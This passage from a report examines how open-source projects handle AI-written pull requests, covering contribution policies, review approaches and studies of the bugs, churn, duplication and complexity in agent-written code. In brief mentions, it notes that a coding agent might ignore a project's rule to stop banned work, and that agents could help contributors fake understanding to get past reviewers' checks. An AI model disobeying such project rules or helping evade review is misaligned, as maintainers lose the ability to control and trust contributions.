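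Most of the survey's respondents would probably do something similar. If they suspected that a newcomer had used AI to send a change without any real involvement in the project, 55.6 percent would ask for proof that the contributor understood the change before reviewing it. Only 12.6 percent would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. Asking takes the maintainer about a minute and gives the contributor a chance to still get the change reviewed.

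Having an owner for a change matters most after the merge, when a contributor the maintainers don't know can disappear. To address this, one project's policy makes contributors answer for the code they publish and maintainers answer for the code they merge and release.

### What projects require

Few projects have written rules about AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78 percent allow AI-assisted contributions and 22 percent discourage or forbid them. Some 51 percent require disclosure, and 74 percent require a human in the loop who checks the change and takes responsibility for it. A larger study, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), found similar proportions, with 70.5 percent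 of policies addressing human involvement and 53.4 percent addressing disclosure.

Disclosure rules are often loosely worded. Some projects ask contributors to disclose AI use only if it was "significant" or "substantial", without saying how much that is. Four of the 118 policies say contributors don't need to disclose it at all. ClickHouse, a database project, compares AI to an editor or a keyboard.

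Ghostty, a program for using the command line, has some of the most detailed rules. It tells people not to contribute if they can't explain, without AI help, what their change does and how it affects the rest of the system. First-time contributors must describe their plan in their own words and wait for a maintainer to vouch for them, and software closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* also requires contributors to name the AI tool they used and say how much of the work it did. People who repeatedly send poor work go on a public list that other projects can use to block them. Maintainers are exempt from the AI rules. In *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*, Hashimoto (2026) announced in April that the project would move elsewhere, so parts of this process may have changed since.

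Ladybird, a web browser, went further. In June, Kling (2026) announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that only maintainers could introduce code from then on. The project closed all open public pull requests and offered no other route for outside code, though it still wants bug reports and technical feedback. Its maintainers use AI tools every day. Kling argues that substantial changes used to show substantial effort, a fair sign of good faith, but no longer do.

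The Rust programming language's rules on AI-written code cover only its main repository. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains that five teams adopted the policy and that it isn't the whole project's position on AI. Contributors must arrange AI-written code with a reviewer in advance, and the code must be well tested and unlikely to break Rust's safety guarantees. According to the news site It's FOSS, the contributor and the reviewer must both understand the code. The Rust project's *Agent instructions* tell agents to stop when a rule bans the work, even if the user confirms the request or names a reviewer, but as with other instructions of this kind, an agent might not obey.

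LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project had managed without such a rule until AI-assisted nuisance contributions increased in 2025.

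The Linux kernel asks contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. A person must also sign off on each change, which means accepting legal responsibility for it (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*).

None of these five projects bans AI-written code outright. They differ more in whom they hold responsible for it. Ghostty, LLVM and the kernel hold the contributor mainly responsible, Ladybird keeps responsibility among its maintainers, and Rust has a contributor and a reviewer share it from the start.

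### The five roles of a pull request

Changing one part of this process can leave another part uncovered, because a pull request does several jobs at once. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, identify five:

- Integration: it groups changes that a team tests and merges together.
- Review: it lets people inspect and discuss the changes.
- Rationale: it records why someone made a change and why the project accepted or rejected it.
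- Accountability: it records who proposed the change and who approved it.
- External contribution: it lets someone without permission to edit the project propose a change.

They then read 50 documents from 31 organisations and individuals, published between October 2025 and October 2026, that proposed or described responses to coding agents. These included product announcements, essays and project policies. The table compares five responses, with the number of documents that linked each one to a role:

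| Response | Roles it supports | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Accountability (10); limits external contribution (13) | How to review the changes that still arrive |
| Disclosure labels | Some help with review and accountability (not counted separately) | Whether anyone understood the change |
| Review prioritised by risk | Review (14) | Whether the risk rating is right |
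| Saved agent sessions | Review (7), rationale (7), accountability (2) | How outsiders contribute |
| Review inside agent conversations | Rationale (8), review (7), integration (4), accountability (1) | How outsiders contribute |

The counts show what people wrote about, not how common each response is, and 22 of the 50 documents came from companies with something to sell.

Of the responses already in use, the documents reported restriction most often. It requires few resources and takes effect immediately. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or turn pull requests off. Projects have restricted other channels too. In January 2026 curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its payments for security reports after AI-generated ones had cut the valid share from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

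Disclosure labels take almost no effort to add, but they rely on contributors being honest. They also describe the tool, when the reviewer mostly needs to know about the contributor, so the two library pull requests would have had the same label.

Saved sessions provide much more detail. A company called Entire stores the agent's prompts, tool calls and full transcript alongside each commit. A reviewer of the renewal fix could search the transcript for any mention of time zones. But a long session can take more time to read than the diff.

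Teams that review code inside agent conversations can do without pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta in which a reviewer opens a side conversation with its own copy of the code, then asks the agent to explain or revise the change. By 16 September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own code this way. Delta was the only replacement for pull requests reported in any of the documents as being in use. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor because its founder didn't want to strand outside contributors.

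None of the 50 documents measured whether any of these mechanisms improves review. Of the 44 documents that took a position on pull requests, 15 offered only arguments and eight offered anecdotes. Twenty-two documents describe the loss of the prompts and decisions behind AI-written code as a problem, but none tested whether saving them helps reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers review the diff either alone or with the prompt, a short summary or the full session. Until someone runs such a test, the choice between these approaches depends mostly on argument and indirect evidence.

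### Should a person understand every change?

The best argument for this rule is that the agent's own tests and an AI reviewer can repeat the agent's misreading of a request. Someone who understands both the change and its purpose can notice that they don't match. Kling points out that each change also has to fit the browser's design and survive later rewriting, and that maintainers have to understand it to look after it. A browser runs untrusted material from the whole internet, so an attacker needs only one well-disguised flaw.

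The rule also shifts some of the work back to the person who saved time by using an agent. Contributors who expect to answer questions about 1,900 lines have a reason to submit fewer. Ghostty lets contributors learn how the code works however they like, and suggests questioning an agent about it until they understand its effects.

The rule is hard to enforce because reviewers can't see whether a contributor understands a change. A contributor can paste a reviewer's question into an agent and send back the answer. Afroz and colleagues think this is harder to keep up over a whole discussion with revisions, but they say it's an open question how quickly agents will learn to get past such checks. Understanding a change also doesn't guarantee that it's correct. The library's developer fully understood her one-character fix but hadn't thought about time zones until a colleague asked.

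The main drawback of having a second person understand every change is the time it takes. A team that can review 40 changes a week and receives 50 has to accept fewer changes or let some through with less scrutiny.

### Should people review only the risky changes?

Reviewers already treat some kinds of change as safer than others. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing respondents would be to accept a change without further explanation if the automated tests passed. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

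| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

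The question about AI always came second and emphasized explanation more, so the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps. The differences between types of change are much larger. Respondents were over 13 times as likely to accept AI-written cleanup as AI-written security code.

These differences are worth using because review time does more good on some changes than on others. Suppose the team with 50 changes a week lets 30 low-risk ones merge on automated checks alone. Its reviewers can then spend twice as long on each of the other 20. If one of the week's five faulty changes is among the 30, and the slower reviews catch 90 percent of the other four, about 1.4 faulty changes get through. Careful reviews of all 50 that caught four of the five would let only one through, but the team doesn't have time for them. The unreviewed fault should also do less damage than the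 ones the reviewers caught.

This depends on sorting the changes correctly, and size is a poor guide. The renewal fix was one character long and changed who could keep a book. The settings that exposed a password in the LSCBench security tests were also a small block. Changes described as leaving behaviour alone can be sorted wrongly too, because the agent may be mistaken about that. Respondents seem to recognise this, since reorganised code had by far the largest gap between human and AI authorship.

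Some respondents wanted the type of evidence, as well as the amount of attention, to depend on a change's risks. A third of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules were of this kind, such as requiring a plan for undoing a database change or screenshots of a new page. Another 15 percent were to send sensitive changes to the person responsible for that area, such as the owner of the login system.

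### Could specifications and checks replace reading the code?

Six of the documents that Treude and Baltes read proposed reviewing the instructions given to the agent, and four of those proposed this instead of reading the generated code. One document proposed eliminating pull requests and human review entirely.

The argument is strongest for large changes. Few people can read 2,000 lines of code as carefully as a one-page description of what the program should do. Automated checks examine the last change of the day as thoroughly as the first. If the specification is right and the checks are good, it matters much less who or what wrote the code, and the team can generate it again when the requirements change. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, suggests that outside contributors to open-source projects send prompts instead of code. Maintainers would improve the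 prompts and generate the code themselves, so they wouldn't have to search a stranger's code for hidden flaws. Nobody has reported a project that works this way.

The main objection is that specifications leave things out. The library's three-period rule was accurate, and a reviewer who read only the rule would have approved it and missed the agent's misreading. Someone other than the coding agent must therefore write checks, which uses up some of the time saved. Security is harder still, because a specification may not mention the protection the code needs, as in LSCBench.

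Responsibility also becomes less clear. Someone who approved the specification can answer for what the team requested but may be unable to explain what it released. Propel, which sells review tools, proposes keeping the diff review and adding a structured record of the agent's goal, limits, permissions and expected evidence. The record gives the reviewer a specification to compare with the code, but this approach saves less time than skipping the diff.

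### What happens to newcomers

Open-source projects have long found future maintainers among strangers who send in small fixes. Afroz and colleagues investigated whether this has become less common. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects, excluding accounts marked as bots, and fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024. They then used the model to project what the 2025 figures would have been if earlier patterns had continued.

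For one-time contributors, who had submitted only one pull request or issue to a project, the share of pull requests merged was 18.18 percent below the projection in relative terms, or about 9 percentage points. This implies a drop from roughly 50 percent to roughly 40 percent.

The study had no comparison group and didn't observe who used AI, so anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024 and found no false effect on pull requests, which is somewhat reassuring. But the estimates seem inconsistent: the merge rate fell 18.18 percent for one-time contributors and 3.45 percent for everyone else, yet only 1.06 percent overall, probably because each figure comes from a separate projection. The direction of the fall is therefore more reliable than its size. The study also doesn't show whether newcomers'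 changes got worse or maintainers got stricter.

Only about 25 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests a week across the 294 projects came from one-time contributors. Restricting first-time contributors would therefore have done little to shorten the queue in these projects. The count may miss some newcomers, though, because someone who sends two careless changes and leaves is classed as a repeat contributor.

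The defences that take the least effort are also the most popular. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by the same researchers, 73 percent said they were likely to tighten automated checks, and 71 percent said they were likely to close submissions without review if they saw obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites. Only 34 percent were likely to recruit more people to sort through submissions. Afroz and colleagues warn that quick rejections may do the most harm to newcomers whose first attempts are clumsy but sincere. The harm would take years to appear, because a project can seem healthy long after it has stopped gaining future maintainers. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending changes to projects they cared about.

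LLVM tries to protect this route by forbidding AI on issues it labels "good first issue". These issues are rarely urgent and exist mainly to help newcomers learn the code, so having an agent fix one defeats the purpose. Vouch, the software behind Ghostty's system, lets projects share their lists of trusted people. That could spare a contributor from having to prove herself to each project, but one maintainer's bad opinion could also count against her in other projects.

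AI tools may also draw more people into open-source projects. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that participation broadened modestly after projects adopted the tools, although a small group still did most of the reviewing.

Rahman and colleagues asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible. Of the respondents, 82.4 percent rated a professional response to the first feedback as highly influential, 81.2 percent said the same of evidence of real testing, and only 23.4 percent said so of an active GitHub profile. A newcomer with no reputation can still earn a reviewer's trust, but she gets no feedback to respond to if the project closes her pull request automatically.

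## Defects and upkeep after the code is merged

Problems with a merged change may surface months later, when a user reports a bug or another developer has to rewrite the code. A project's history records every later edit but seldom links it to the earlier change that made it necessary. Researchers have to infer that link, and their methods produce many errors.

### Tracing a bug to its cause

The standard method, from 2005, is called SZZ after the initials of its three inventors. It works backwards from the repair:

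1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, usually by searching their messages for words such as "fix" or "crash".
2. List the existing lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines.
4. Label those earlier commits "bug-inducing".

The library's renewal fix replaced the line `if today < loan.due_date:`, so SZZ would blame the last commit that changed that line. That is correct if the commit introduced the strict comparison. But if a later commit renamed `due` to `due_date`, SZZ would blame the renaming. Reformatting a file can cause the same error. The first step also causes errors, because a commit message like "fix typo in the manual" looks like a bug fix.

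Bugs caused by missing code are a bigger problem for SZZ. A developer can fix the page that never checks who owns a loan by only adding lines, which leaves SZZ no deleted line to trace. For *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial project histories with known bug causes and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. No configuration passed any of the 17 cases of omitted or deleted code, and in the 14 where the fix only added code, none returned any commits. Security vulnerabilities often consist of a missing check, so SZZ probably undercounts them.

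Artificial histories can't show how often the tools go wrong in real projects. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, using real fixes in which the developers had named the commit that caused the bug. PyDriller, a widely used tool, found 67 percent of the commits that had caused bugs, but only 39 percent of the commits it flagged had caused one. At those rates, if 100 commits caused bugs, PyDriller would flag about 172 commits, 67 correctly and 105 wrongly.

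### Bugs from agentic and human pull requests

In July 2026, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used PyDriller to compare 2,275 merged agentic pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts, then randomly discarded pull requests from the larger group in each part until both groups were the same size. They counted a pull request as bug-inducing if the SZZ algorithm traced a later fix to at least one of its commits.

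The agentic pull requests had a lower bug-inducing rate in all four parts. Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for running four tests. The differences were also tiny, with a Cramér's V of at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

The study found no sign that merged agentic changes cause more bugs, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference because SZZ's errors make the two groups look more alike. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human changes and 150 of 1,000 agentic changes cause bugs, and a tool catches 67 percent of those but also wrongly flags 12 percent of the sound changes, which gives roughly PyDriller's precision. The tool would flag 175 human changes and about 203 agentic ones, so a true difference of 50 percent would appear as 16 percent.

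The mix of tasks may also make the agents look better than they are, since a change to documentation can hardly crash a program. Developers used the agents mostly for documentation, updates to outside packages and tests, and the matching didn't account for the type of task.

The agents' bug-inducing rate fell significantly between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to work with the agents, or that the agents had improved. Both are plausible, but people had also had less time to find bugs in the later changes.

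Even if agents leave the rate of bugs per change the same, a team can have more bugs to fix because it merges more changes. If 4 percent of changes cause a bug, a team that merges 50 changes a week creates two bugs a week. If agents help it merge 100, it creates four.

CodeRabbit has published a count of the issues in 470 pull requests. The company sells AI code review, so it benefits when AI-written code appears to need more review. The count also doesn't measure how many bugs reach users, since many issues concern style and reviewers can correct the others before the merge.

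### How long agent-written code lasts

Another way to judge code is to see how soon people rewrite it. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, about 21,000 of them by people and the rest by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. To study what happened to the code, they took 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each agent and for the human group. They then checked the code three days, one week and three weeks later, using two main measures:

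- The survival rate is the share of added lines that are still there, unchanged.
- The churn rate compares the lines that later commits add or modify in the same files with the total number of changed lines.

Human code lasted longer than the agents' code. Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact after three days, and the share was lower for every agent at all three checks. The differences were statistically significant but small, with a Cliff's delta between 0.05 and 0.14, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. Churn was higher for the agents, most clearly for Claude Code. Most of the rewriting happened in the first few days.

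Part of the gap may come from the size of the changes. If every line has a 1 percent chance of being edited, a 10-line commit has a 90 percent chance of staying unchanged, and a 100-line commit has a 37 percent chance. The median pull request in the sample was about 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. The study also started timing at the first commit in each pull request, or the second for Copilot, which tends to begin with an empty one, so some of the edits it counted may have been corrections made during review, before the merge.

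It isn't clear that rewriting is bad, either. A developer may rewrite a line to fix a bug, add a feature or rename a variable, and Popescu and colleagues didn't separate these reasons. A line that survives may also be wrong. The library's strict comparison could have survived for years because few members try to renew on the due date. Three weeks is also a short time in the life of a program.

### Duplicated code

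If an agent duplicates an existing function, as with the library's date comparison, a developer may later fix a bug in one version and leave it in the other.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project. Ordinary duplicate detectors look for matching text, but an agent's copy often uses different names and structure. The researchers therefore had a model turn every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. They scored each pull request like this:

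redundancy score = the highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers used another tool to exclude functions that someone had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agentic pull requests and 0.153 for human ones, a statistically significant difference.

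That is 1.87 times as high, but the score measures how close the single closest match is, not how much code the agents duplicated. A pull request with 20 new functions also has more chances of a close match than one with two, and Huang and colleagues don't report adjusting for this. All the redundancy data come from one project.

They also used a model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agentic pull requests contained less anger and disgust, and the researchers conclude that reviewers overlook the duplication because the code looks plausible. The evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't check whether reviewers of the most redundant changes had noticed the duplication, and a reviewer can ask for a duplicate to be removed without getting angry.

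### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

Duplication and needless complexity build up over many changes, so it makes sense to follow whole projects. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, identified 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, using the date when a Cursor configuration file first appeared. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file, then compared how the two groups changed from month to month. These are the average effects after adoption:

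| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +30.3% | Yes |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The complexity score estimates how hard the code is to follow, and it rises when, for example, conditions are nested inside other conditions. The speed gains disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

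Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they tend to grow with the amount of code. In a second analysis that adjusted more closely for this growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher. So most of the extra warnings seem to come from writing more code, while some of the extra complexity comes from how the code was written.

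Higher complexity also predicted fewer new lines of code the following month. He et al. calculate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's gain in speed, which is unlikely, so they suspect that many developers also stopped using Cursor after trying it. A configuration file doesn't show whether anyone kept using Cursor after setting it up, but the effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects whose developers kept editing the file, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

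The duplication result conflicts with Huang and colleagues less than it seems to, because the scanner in the Cursor study usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten consecutive statements, or 100 words and symbols, match. If the library's agent wrote a second date function with different code from the first, the redundancy score could rise without the scanner detecting any duplication.

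### Working code that maintainers wouldn't merge

Maintainers try to anticipate these problems, which is one reason they reject working code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often they do this. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

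Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 percent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their scores on the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 fixes, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty.

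The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or it fell short of the project's standards for code quality. The tests missed the first two kinds of fault, and the third mostly affects upkeep. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

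The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, so many of the rejected changes might have been accepted after another round or two of review. However, the maintainers agreed to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require, and so may have accepted changes they would otherwise have rejected. All five models are now well out of date. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark that adds maintainers' criteria to its tests, shows that current models still fall short on many tasks, but it doesn't separate the failures in the same way.

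Tests can also reject fixes that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI found this in its audits of SWE-bench, but METR saw little of it in its sample. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only one of the 27 bug reports involved.

### Why the findings conflict

Studies disagree on whether agents make larger changes than people. Popescu and colleagues found that agents other than Codex tended to do so. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agentic pull requests with 5,081 human ones and found that the agentic ones were smaller and touched fewer files. The first study measured all pull requests when they were opened, while the second added up every commit in those that were merged. The choice of average also matters. In the second study, the typical human pull request had more commits than the typical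 agentic one, but the totals work out to a mean of about 18 commits per agentic pull request and fewer than five per human one. A small number of very large agentic pull requests would explain this.

Results for "agentic" code average over tools that people use in very different ways. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of the agentic pull requests in the data that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used, while Popescu and colleagues sampled the agents more evenly. A result based mostly on Codex may not hold for Claude Code.

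In the study by Popescu and colleagues, about three-quarters of the Codex and Jules pull requests went to projects with no stars, compared with 40.5 percent of the human ones. Many of these are probably personal projects, where the owner merges a change at once and rewrites it the next day. The bug comparison excluded such projects.

Most of the projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent features were new. The other studies use pull requests from 2025 or earlier, so none of this evidence covers the models developers use now.

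Some code counted as human-written is AI-written, because users can turn off the line that credits Claude Code, and Codex's commits often appear under the developer's own name. This makes human and AI code look more alike than they are. For example, if agents caused bugs in 15 percent of changes and people in 10 percent, the true gap would be five points. If agents had also made a fifth of the "human" changes, the measured human rate would be 11 percent and the gap would shrink to four points.

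Some of the findings are also compatible. Agent-written code could need more rewriting without causing more recorded bugs if developers catch the faults in the first few days and fix them before anyone reports them.

### What a team can track

A team can record at the time what these researchers had to guess later. It can note on each change whether an agent wrote it and what kind of task it was for. Whoever fixes a bug can name the commit that caused it, as Linux kernel developers do with a "Fixes:" tag. This works even when the fix only adds code, though finding that commit may take some investigation, and some bugs have more than one cause.

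| What to track | What it can reveal | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs, with the change that caused each | Which kinds of change go wrong most often | Bugs that nobody has reported yet |
| Reversed changes and urgent fixes | Faults that appear soon after release | Faults that take months to appear |
| New lines rewritten within a few weeks | Code that didn't last | Whether the cause was a fault or a new request |
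| Duplication and complexity | Code that may be hard to maintain | Copies written differently, and whether anyone actually had trouble |
| Hours spent on upkeep | The total cost of looking after the code | Which changes caused the work |
| Outages | The most serious failures | Whether an agent's involvement was the cause |

Outages are hard to attribute to AI-written code. If an agent wrote a faulty database change, a person approved it and the release system sent it to every server at once, any of the three could have prevented the failure. A label such as "AI-assisted" doesn't show how much the agent contributed, and most teams have too few outages to compare rates.

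Small numbers also make the other measures hard to interpret. A team that merges 50 changes a week merges 600 in 12 weeks. If 4 percent of them cause bugs, the team will have about 24 bugs to compare. If agents wrote half of the changes, a split of 15 bugs from agents and nine from people could easily be due to chance. The team would need to keep counting for much longer, and by then it may have switched to a different model.
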